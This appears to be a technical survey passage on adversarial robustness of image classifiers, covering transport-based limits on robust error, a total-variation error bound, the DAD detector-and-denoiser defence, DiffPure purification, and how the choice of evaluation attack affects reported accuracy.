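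Given n images of each class, we pair as many images from opposite classes as possible, using each image at most once and pairing only images within 2ε of each other. If there are k pairs, every classifier makes at least k errors on the 2n images under attack. By the König–Egerváry theorem on matchings, we can always remove k images so that no two remaining images from opposite classes lie within 2ε. The ε-balls around the remaining images of one class then don't overlap those of the other, so some classifier labels all of them correctly. The least robust error is therefore k/(2n).

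For general distributions P₀ and P₁ of two equally common classes, it is

½ (1 − D),

where D is the smallest share of mass that a transport plan from P₀ to P₁ has to move further than 2ε. Without an attack, D is the total variation between the classes, and the formula gives the lowest error of a detector from the earlier section. Bhagoji and colleagues prove the general result for all measurable classifiers. Pydi and Jog give a shorter proof for classifiers that assign one label to a closed set.

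Suppose the classes are Gaussians on a line with standard deviation σ and means at −2σ and 2σ. The best classifier puts its threshold at 0 and misclassifies 2.3% of natural inputs. With ε = σ, an attacker can push any input within σ of the threshold across it, so the error rises to 15.9%, the chance that a Gaussian variable falls more than one standard deviation below its mean. The transport calculation gives the same error. Moving part of one class by exactly 2σ matches 31.7% of its mass with the other class, and half of that is 15.9%.

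| Perturbation budget ε | Least robust error |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.3% |
| 0.5σ | 6.7% |
| σ | 15.9% |
| 1.5σ | 30.9% |
| 2σ or more | 50% |

The same threshold is best at every budget below 2σ, so nothing in this example forces a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. That can change when the attacker's norm doesn't match the shape of the data. Consider 101 independent features with standard deviation 1. In one class the first feature has mean 2 and each of the other 100 has mean 0.2, and in the other class the signs are reversed. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 can erase the difference in all the weak features. The formula of Bhagoji and colleagues then gives:

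| Classifier | Natural error | Robust error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best without an attack, uses all features | 0.2% | 10% |
| Best under the attack, uses only the first feature | 2.3% | 3.6% |

The weak features carry real information together, but a robust classifier has to ignore them.

The W1 distance between the classes also gives a lower bound on robust error, but it is often useless. Pydi and Jog prove that the lowest possible robust error is at least ½(1 − W1/(2ε)). In the Gaussian example with ε = σ, W1 is 4σ, so the bound is −50%, while the true value is 15.9%. The exact formula depends on how much mass can be matched within 2ε, which can be a lot even when W1 is large.

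An attacker with an average budget can force even more errors. Suppose one class lies entirely at 0 and the other is uniform between 0 and 1. With ε = ¼, an ordinary attacker can match the half of the second class that lies below ½, so the least robust error is 25%. An attacker with a W1 budget of ¼ can halve every value in the second class and spread the first class evenly between 0 and ½. The classes then have the same distribution, and the error is 50%. (Pydi and Jog use a budget of ¾ in their version of this example and give an error of 3/8 for the ordinary attacker. By their own theorem it should be ½, because no two inputs are more than 1 apart.)

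### Limits computed on real images

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the limit for classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 2,000 training images per class. They measured the distance between every pair of images from opposite classes, then found the largest matching that used only pairs within twice the budget of each other. They compared the result with the performance of adversarially trained networks under a PGD attack limited in Euclidean norm.

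The networks' errors were above the limit, and the gap grew with the budget, most clearly on CIFAR-10. The true gap could be wider, since PGD may miss some adversarial images. Adversarial training failed to converge at Euclidean budgets above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet the two CIFAR-10 classes are further apart than those of the other datasets, and an attacker would need a much larger budget to make every classifier no better than chance.

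For max-norm attacks, the limit was almost always zero. It reached 50% at a budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Overlap between these training images therefore can't explain why networks make so many errors at 8/255.

But a limit of zero on a sample doesn't prove that a robust classifier exists for the whole distribution. Suppose both classes follow the same isotropic Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, so no classifier can beat guessing, even without an attack. Samples from the two classes still lie about 19.6 apart, so a matching with any Euclidean budget well below 9.8 would find no pairs. The calculation gives the exact limit for the images in the sample, but on average it underestimates the limit for new images.

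Pydi and Jog made similar calculations for CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, with and without data augmentation. They also found limits above zero, so at those budgets no classifier can be fully robust, even on its own training set.

With more than two classes, matching pairs of images can undercount the errors an attacker can force. If an attacker can move images of a dog, a cat and a horse to the same point, any classifier gets at least two of the three wrong, but a matching can pair only two of them and so guarantees only one error. Calculating limits for ten-class problems therefore requires considering larger groups of images as well as pairs.

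### Robustness to ordinary changes in the data

Robustness over a small W∞ ball is little evidence of robustness to changes such as new lighting or different backgrounds. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 already exceeds a budget of 8/255, or 0.031. A change in how often certain images occur can be even larger in W∞ distance. The Waterbirds dataset contains land birds and water birds, mostly in front of matching backgrounds. If the share of matching backgrounds falls from 95% to 50%, a transport plan has to turn many images into quite different ones. The KL divergence of the new mixture from the old one is only 0.83 if the images within each group stay the same, so a KL ball of moderate radius can include this change.

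Adversarial training can make such a shift more harmful. A model may rely on a spurious feature, such as the background, that usually agrees with the label but doesn't determine it. Moayeri and colleagues found in 2022 that adversarial training in the Euclidean norm increases this reliance, and that max-norm training does so when the spurious feature has the larger scale.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, study the conditions in more detail using a linear classifier and two Gaussian features. The core feature always agrees with the label, while the spurious feature agrees with probability ζ. They train one classifier on natural data, use its gradient to perturb the data once, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. They then test both classifiers on data with ζ = ½.

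For example, suppose the core feature has mean 1, the spurious feature has mean 2, both have standard deviation 1, and the classifier weights them equally. This classifier is right on 98% of inputs where the features agree and 24% where they disagree. Its accuracy is 95% when ζ = 0.95 but only 61% on the balanced test data. A classifier that used only the core feature would score 84% on both.

Wang and colleagues found no reliable gain from Euclidean perturbations. Max-norm perturbations improved balanced accuracy when the spurious correlation was moderate. When the correlation was strong, they helped only if the core feature separated the classes better than the spurious feature did. Otherwise, they made the classifier worse.

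A rough calculation with the same two features suggests why. The average signal in the spurious feature is (2ζ − 1) times its mean, because the feature points the wrong way on some inputs. With ζ = 0.95, this signal is 1.8, compared with 1 for the core feature. A max-norm attack of 0.1 removes 10% of the core signal but only 6% of the spurious one, which makes the spurious feature more useful relative to the core feature. With ζ = 0.6, the spurious signal is 0.4, and the same attack removes 25% of it. A Euclidean attack changes each feature in proportion to its weight in the classifier. In this model, the best classifier gives the spurious feature less weight than would be proportional to its average signal, so the attack removes a smaller share of the spurious signal than of the core one.

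Experiments with full adversarial training, in which the perturbations change at every step, showed the same pattern, but all of them used linear classifiers on synthetic data with two features. For real images, nobody can easily measure how well the core and spurious features separate the classes, so a developer can't yet use these conditions to predict the effect. AdvProp's gains on damaged photographs show that training partly on adversarial images can help with some ordinary shifts.

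## Whether a smaller discrepancy means fewer errors

A developer can reduce the discrepancy between natural and adversarial data by training a network that repairs attacked inputs. Whether the classifier then makes fewer errors depends on which measure of discrepancy has decreased. A small total variation distance limits the errors if an assumption about the labels holds, but a small maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) doesn't limit them.

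### A bound on the adversarial error

The bound comes from *One Stone, Two Birds* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025), the published version of *DDAD*. For two classes,

adversarial error ≤ natural error + L1 divergence between natural and adversarial inputs.

A short proof gives a slightly better result. Let P be the distribution of natural inputs, Q the distribution of adversarial inputs, and B the set of inputs that the classifier labels wrongly. If an input has the same true label whichever distribution it came from, B is a fixed set. The natural error is then P(B) and the adversarial error is Q(B). By the definition of total variation,

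adversarial error − natural error = Q(B) − P(B) ≤ TV(P, Q).

Total variation is half the L1 divergence, so the shorter proof halves the extra term, and it works for any number of classes. The paper's proof adds up the difference between the two densities over all inputs, including regions where Q has less mass than P, but only regions where Q has more mass can raise the error. With a natural error of 5% and a total variation of 0.2, the paper's bound is 45% and the shorter proof gives 25%.

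Zhang (2025) calls the bound tight in the slides *Leveraging Distributional Discrepancies For Accuracy-robustness Trade-off*. It is tight with total variation, since the two sides are equal for a classifier that errs exactly where Q has more mass than P. With the L1 divergence, they are equal only when P = Q.

Both versions count errors. If a loss can reach M instead of 1, the total variation term grows by a factor of M. Cross-entropy has no maximum, so the argument gives no bound for it.

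The inequality also implies that an attack that raises the error from 6% to 100% must produce a total variation of at least 0.94, so some detector can distinguish natural from adversarial inputs with an error rate of at most 3%. The proof gives one such detector, which flags every input in B. But a defender couldn't use it in practice, because checking whether an input is in B requires the true label, which is what the classifier is meant to predict.

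### The assumption about labels

The proof fails if an input's true label can differ between the natural and adversarial data. This happens in the toy example from the first section, where the attacker swaps inputs at 0 (label −1) with inputs at 1 (label +1). The L1 divergence and the natural error are both zero, but the adversarial error is 100%, so the bound fails.

Zhang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no perturbation within the budget changes an input's true label. In the toy example, the point 1 would need the label +1 as a natural input and −1 as a perturbed copy of 0. The same conflict arises whenever two natural inputs of different classes lie within 2ε of each other, so the assumption requires classes to be more than 2ε apart. Some classifier is then perfectly robust, by the transport argument in the previous section.

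The assumption that a step of length ε cannot change the label can only apply to perturbations of natural inputs. The paper, however, states its corollary for every point in the input space. If the assumption held at every point, one could turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat in many small steps, and the label would still have to be "dog".

The paper's proof contains a term for how often the two labellings disagree on natural data, and the assumption sets it to zero. The bound therefore lacks the extra constant in the domain-adaptation bound behind AFD, but only because it assumes more. The assumption is plausible for small changes to photographs, since Bhagoji and colleagues found that the classes they tested had almost no overlap at max-norm budgets around 8/255.

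The assumption is harder to justify when the bound is applied to a denoiser, with Q as the distribution of repaired images. A denoiser isn't limited to changes of size ε, so it could turn every attacked dog into a natural-looking cat and every attacked cat into a natural-looking dog. With equally many dogs and cats, the total variation could then be zero while the classifier got every original label wrong.

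### From total variation to a measured MMD

Even if the labels are shared, the bound is useless when natural and adversarial data barely overlap. For the shifted Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, total variation is 0.9995, so the bound on the error is about 100%. The L1 version becomes useless at a total variation of 0.5. If a detector is 95% accurate on a balanced set of new inputs, total variation is at least 0.9, so the bound is too loose to be informative about the error caused by easily detected attacks.

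A denoiser that reduced total variation to 0.1 without changing any labels would make the bound useful, because the error could then exceed the natural error by at most 10 percentage points. But no general method can confirm such a value from samples of images. Zhang and colleagues therefore minimise MMD, although a small MMD doesn't limit total variation, as the Gaussian example showed.

Tuning the kernel raises MMD for the attacks used in tuning, but doesn't close this gap for other attacks. Computing MMD on semantic features creates another problem. In the earlier example of dogs and cats that exchange features, MMD on the features is zero, yet the classifier gets every attacked image wrong. The true label of each image may still be clear from its pixels, in which case the shared-label assumption holds for the images but fails for the features on which MMD is computed.

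### Does evading the test cost the attacker errors?

Zhang and colleagues also use the bound to argue that an attacker who wants to evade a detector based on discrepancy would have to settle for fewer errors. To evade the detector, the attacker has to bring the adversarial data closer to the natural data, which lowers the bound on the adversarial error. They suggest that this helps explain why batch tests have held up against adaptive attacks.

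The argument is correct when total variation is zero, provided the adversarial and natural data share labels. Above zero, a lower upper bound on the error doesn't necessarily mean a lower error. If the natural error is 6%, an attacker can reduce total variation from 1 to 0.94 and still make the classifier wrong on every input. With the same natural error, a total variation of 0.5 allows an error as high as 56%.

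The attacker also doesn't have to reduce total variation to evade a test. A test flags a batch only if a particular statistic exceeds a threshold, so the attacker only has to keep that statistic low. Some reported attacks match the measured statistics of natural data and still cause errors. In the adaptive evaluations covered in earlier sections, SAMMD detected the attacks designed against it, but USAD missed more than half the batches from one adaptive attack.

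Mixing adversarial and natural images also avoids the dilemma. If a share λ of a batch is adversarial, total variation and the increase in the average error are both multiplied by λ. With 10 adversarial images in a batch of 100, total variation is at most 0.1. The theorem still holds, because the average error over all 100 images rises by at most 10 percentage points. But the classifier may be wrong on all 10 adversarial images, and a low average error doesn't stop an attacker who needs only one altered image to get through.

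### Repairing flagged batches

A defender who discards every flagged batch also loses any natural images in it. Distributional-discrepancy-based adversarial defence (DAD), which the first preprint calls DDAD, repairs flagged images instead of discarding them. It uses the same tuned MMD to train the denoiser and to detect attacks:

1. Make adversarial versions of natural training images with the minimum-margin attack, a faster alternative to AutoAttack, and tune the SAMMD kernel to separate the two sets.
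2. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the adversarial images and pass them through the denoiser, a network that outputs an image of the same size.
3. Update the denoiser to reduce the squared MMD between natural and repaired images, plus 0.01 times the cross-entropy loss of a fixed classifier on the repaired images.
4. In use, compute the squared MMD between each incoming batch and a reference set of natural images that the training didn't use.
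5. If the result is below a threshold, send the batch straight to the classifier. Otherwise, pass it through the denoiser first.

Step 3 needs cross-entropy because MMD compares whole sets of images. A denoiser that ignored its input and returned unrelated natural photographs would have an MMD close to zero. Cross-entropy penalises such a denoiser because the classifier has to recover the label of each original image from its repaired version.

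The theorem motivates only the MMD term, so it would help to know how well a denoiser trained on cross-entropy alone performs. The preprint's ablations cover the added noise, the threshold and the detector, but don't include this test. Adding the noise during training raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 65.31% to 67.53%.

Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds on validation data, 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for ImageNet. They explain the lower value by the smaller ImageNet budget of 4/255, which leaves adversarial data closer to natural data. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was the same for every threshold they tried from 0.05 to 0.7. On ImageNet, the choice mattered far more:

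| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.010 and 0.015 | 76.61% | 53.75% |
| 0.020 and 0.025 | 78.61% | 53.75% |
| 0.030 to 0.050 | 78.61% | 0.46% |

At a threshold of 0.03, nearly all the attacked batches apparently scored below the threshold and went straight to the classifier, which mislabelled more than 99% of the images. The classifier can therefore fail on almost every image when the squared MMD is under 0.03, even if the kernel has been tuned to make that value as large as possible relative to its noise. The table also shows that raising the threshold from 0.025 to 0.03 removed nearly all the protection, so the defender has little margin for error in setting it.

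### What the accuracy figures compare

The preprint compares DAD with adversarially trained classifiers and with two defences that clean images with a diffusion model. One is DiffPure, from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022). The other comes from *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), whose test procedure Zhang and colleagues follow. The CIFAR-10 results are for WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255, and the ImageNet results are for ResNet-50 at 4/255.

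| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAD | 94.16% | 67.53% | 78.61% | 53.85% |
| Most robust adversarially trained baseline | 87.51% | 63.38% | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| DiffPure | 90.07% | 46.84% | 71.48% | 38.71% |
| Purifier from *Robust Evaluation* | 90.16% | 55.82% | 70.74% | 42.15% |

The robust accuracies come from different attacks. The comparison uses AutoAttack on the adversarially trained models because they were already trained on PGD examples. It tests DAD and the diffusion defences using PGD with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over 20 random runs of the defence at each step. This attack takes 200 steps on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet.

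In the threshold experiment on CIFAR-10, DAD's robust accuracy was lower under PGD with EOT (66.98%) than under AutoAttack (72.21%). Testing each defence with the attack that seems to lower its accuracy most is reasonable, but the ranking then depends on both attacks coming equally close to the true worst case.

DAD's lead over adversarial training is also smaller on a larger network. With WideResNet-70-16, DAD had a robust accuracy of 67.68% on CIFAR-10, compared with 66.56% for the best adversarially trained baseline. These baselines all date from 2022 or earlier, and later models have done better on RobustBench, including one trained with the decoupled KL loss, for which Cui and colleagues reported a record. The comparison therefore doesn't show where DAD stands against the current leaders. DAD also has an advantage over an ordinary classifier because it receives 100 images before selecting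 how to treat any of them.

A bigger concern is that the attack in the preprint's pseudocode makes attacked batches easier to detect. The attacker increases the sum of the squared MMD and the weighted cross-entropy, which pushes the batches further from natural data. An attacker who wanted to avoid detection would try to lower the MMD. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, they don't test the supposed dilemma.

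The robustness comes from the denoiser rather than the detector. When Zhang and colleagues sent every CIFAR-10 image through the denoiser, robust accuracy was 71.76% and clean accuracy was 85.07%. Adding the detector lowered robust accuracy to 67.53% but raised clean accuracy to 94.16%, because most natural images then skipped the denoiser. The detector also makes the defense depend on a threshold that an attacker may be able to stay below.

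DAD did better against attackers who didn't have access to the protected network. Against PGD attacks made for four other networks, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 81%, and raising the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 12/255 lowered it by at most about one percentage point. DAD processed the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 32 seconds on one GPU.

### Batches that contain both kinds of image

DAD's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was unstable until batches reached about 100 images, so Zhang and colleagues used batches of 100 throughout. On a website, a batch of that size would usually contain images from many people, few of them attackers.

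The table gives accuracy over all images in a batch as the adversarial share rises, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Defence | 10% adversarial | 20% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAD | 91.22% | 87.15% | 81.77% | 77.78% | 67.53% |
| Most robust adversarially trained baseline | 85.10% | 82.68% | 80.27% | 75.45% | 63.38% |
| Purifier from *Robust Evaluation* | 86.73% | 83.29% | 79.86% | 72.99% | 55.82% |

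As the share of adversarial images in a batch rises, DAD's accuracy falls fastest at first. Zhang and colleagues explain that batches with few adversarial images usually pass as natural, while batches with more go through the denoiser. The results fit this explanation, since at shares between 30% and 60%, DAD's accuracy is within one point of the accuracy calculated from the denoiser-only figures for the same mixture.

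The result at 10% is harder to explain. Natural images make up 90% of the batch, and at 94.16% accuracy they contribute 84.7 points to the batch's accuracy. The other 6.5 points must come from the adversarial images, so the classifier labelled about 65% of them correctly. Attacks on an undefended classifier usually leave far fewer correct. A likely reason is that the attack was designed for the classifier with the denoiser in front of it, but the batch went straight to the classifier.

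If the attack had succeeded on every adversarial image, accuracy would have been 84.7% when 10% of the batch was adversarial and 75.3% when 20% was. Both figures are lower than those for the two other defences in the table. DAD's apparent advantage in lightly mixed batches may therefore disappear under an attack that matches the route the batch takes through the defence.

A robust classifier would limit the damage when the detector misses a batch. Zhang and colleagues tried this by placing DAD in front of adversarially trained models. In one set of tests with batches of 100, DAD raised the accuracy of a TRADES model from 46.93% to 51.68% on fully adversarial batches, and from 70.27% to 70.59% when 10% of the data was adversarial. With this combination, the defender no longer depends entirely on the threshold, but loses the high clean accuracy that was DAD's main attraction.

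### Removing a perturbation with noise

DiffPure reduces the discrepancy without measuring it. It needs no adversarial examples for training and handles each image on its own:

1. Mix the incoming image x with random noise to get √α x + √(1 − α) z, where z is standard Gaussian noise and α lies between 0 and 1. A lower α means more noise.
2. Run a diffusion model backwards from that noise level, removing a little noise at each step.
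3. Give the resulting image to an ordinary classifier.

Nie and colleagues justify the first step with a theorem. As noise increases, the KL divergence between the noisy natural distribution and the noisy adversarial distribution falls continually until the two are equal. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise* (2022) gives the rate,

change in KL per unit of time = −½ g² × average of ‖∇ log p_t − ∇ log q_t‖²,

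where g sets how fast the process adds noise, p_t and q_t are the two densities at time t, and the average is over noisy natural inputs. The right-hand side can't be positive, so KL never rises. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) proves the same theorem for audio recordings.

For the shifted Gaussian, one can calculate how much noise it takes. Noise with standard deviation s raises the variance from σ² to σ² + s² and leaves the means alone, so the earlier formula gives KL = ‖δ‖²/(2(σ² + s²)). *CLIPure* (2025) uses the formula for equal variances to analyse the purification of CLIP's representations of images. (Step 1 also shrinks the image, but rescaling both distributions doesn't change KL. Mixing with a given α has the same effect as adding noise with s = √((1 − α)/α).)

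The next table uses σ = 0.25 and a shift of 8/255 in each of 3,072 coordinates. The last column shows how the noise affects image content by giving the lowest possible error rate for distinguishing two equally common classes whose means are a Euclidean distance of 3 apart.

| Standard deviation of the noise | KL, natural to adversarial | Total variation | Lowest error between the two classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
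| 0 | 24.2 | 0.9995 | below 0.001% |
| 0.25 | 12.1 | 0.986 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.60 | 7.3% |

Noise as strong as the natural variation of the pixels halves KL but hardly changes total variation. Noise four times as strong lowers KL to 1.4 and starts to make the classes hard to tell apart. In this model, noise divides KL by the same factor for every shift, whether it comes from an attacker or from the difference between two classes, so it can't affect only the attack. Purification works only to the extent that the differences between classes are larger than the perturbation.

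The diffusion model can't recover the lost information. Its output depends only on the noisy image, its training and fresh random numbers, so it can't increase the total variation or KL divergence between the two sets. This helps against the attack, since the purified versions of natural and adversarial images are at least as hard to distinguish as the noisy ones. But if the noise has hidden whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, the model can only fill in a plausible animal, which may be the wrong one.

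### How much the theorem guarantees

A similar calculation for a single image avoids the assumption about labels. If an attacker moves an image by a distance r without knowing which noise the defender will draw, the noisy versions of the original and of the attacked image are two Gaussians a distance r apart. The chance that the whole defence gives the right answer can therefore fall by at most

2Φ(r/(2s)) − 1.

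A change of 8/255 in every pixel value has r = 1.74. With s = 0.25, the formula allows the chance of a correct answer to fall by 99.95 percentage points, which is practically no guarantee. With s = 1, it allows a fall of about 62 points. To limit the fall to 10 points, the defender would need s = 6.9, which is almost seven times the full range of a pixel value and would destroy almost all of the picture.

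The contraction of KL therefore can't by itself explain why DiffPure works at noise levels that keep an image recognisable. Any success at those levels has to come from what the diffusion model has learned about photographs and from the properties of real attacks. The noise may remove a perturbation designed to fool a classifier, although it might not remove a different perturbation of the same size.

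Nie and colleagues also bound the distance between the purified image and the original natural image by the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the amount of noise. The bound is smallest with no noise, when the purified image is just the attacked image, so the theorem accounts for the error that noise adds but not for its benefit. For 3,072 pixel values and a 95% guarantee, noise with a standard deviation of 0.14 already adds about 11.5 to the bound, while the attack contributes 1.74.

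Nie and colleagues expect a "sweet spot" between too little noise and too much, and defenders find it by experiment. *Robust Evaluation* describes the same trade-off. The best level can differ from image to image, and *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) sets it separately for each one. It uses the gradient of the log density, as EPS does, because Zhang and his co-authors found that the gradient's length grows with the perturbation budget. Images that look natural by this measure get less noise. On CIFAR-10, this raised DiffPure's clean accuracy by 3.58 points without lowering its robust accuracy.

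This resembles DAD's two routes, but adjusts the noise gradually instead of using a threshold. It has a similar weak point, since an attacked image that scored as natural would get too little noise. Zhang also notes in his slides that training a diffusion model takes a lot of computation, purification is slow, and natural images still receive some noise.

A generative model can also help during adversarial training. In *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) train an autoencoder on natural images and use it to pull adversarial images towards natural ones while the classifier learns. They report better robustness than earlier adversarial training methods. After the autoencoder step, statistics of the adversarial images also correlated more closely with those of natural images, but by the arguments above, this doesn't show that the closer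 correlation caused the improvement.

### Purification under stronger attacks

Published results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 depend heavily on the attack:

| Attack | Robust accuracy of DiffPure |
| --- | --- |
| BPDA with EOT | 81.40% |
| AutoAttack, in the original paper | 70.64% |
| PGD with EOT, 200 steps | 46.84% |

BPDA, or backward pass differentiable approximation, computes the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. This takes little compute but ignores how a perturbation changes the purifier's output. DAD shows a similar gap, with 87.13% under BPDA and 67.53% under PGD, both with EOT.

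Nie and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by computing the gradient through their whole purifier, DiffPure. Ordinary backpropagation stores the result of every denoising step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. They instead used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation alongside the first and uses a constant amount of memory. The gradient is accurate only if the numerical solution is accurate. They reported robust accuracies up to 5.44 points higher than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and up to 7.68 points higher on ImageNet. In the later comparison by Zhang and colleagues, DiffPure was 16.5 points below the best adversarially trained model on CIFAR-10.

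Randomness makes the evaluation harder still. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the concern that randomness masks the gradient and makes a defence look stronger than it is. The same image can also be purified differently on each run, so one correct answer doesn't show that the defence will be right the next time. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a purifier with only nine denoising steps, small enough for exact gradients to be computed, and estimated its worst-case accuracy at 14.1%. The figure doesn't apply to DiffPure, which is a stronger purifier. Even with the small purifier, the experiment took two days on two high-end graphics processors.

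Reported accuracy is higher for more recent purifiers. *NADD* (2026) outperforms earlier diffusion-based methods on CIFAR-10 under both PGD with EOT and AutoAttack. It is more accurate than adversarial training under AutoAttack but less accurate under PGD, the attack that had revealed DiffPure's weakness.

*TARO* (2026) reports a robust accuracy of 88.56% on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-70-16. The attack used in this test targets the purifier and the classifier together, but it takes only 20 steps, compared with the 200 that Zhang and colleagues used on the same dataset, and it approximates the gradient through the purifier with a single step. Until someone tests *TARO* with a longer attack and more exact gradients, its result is better read as an upper limit on robust accuracy than as evidence that purification has overtaken adversarial training.
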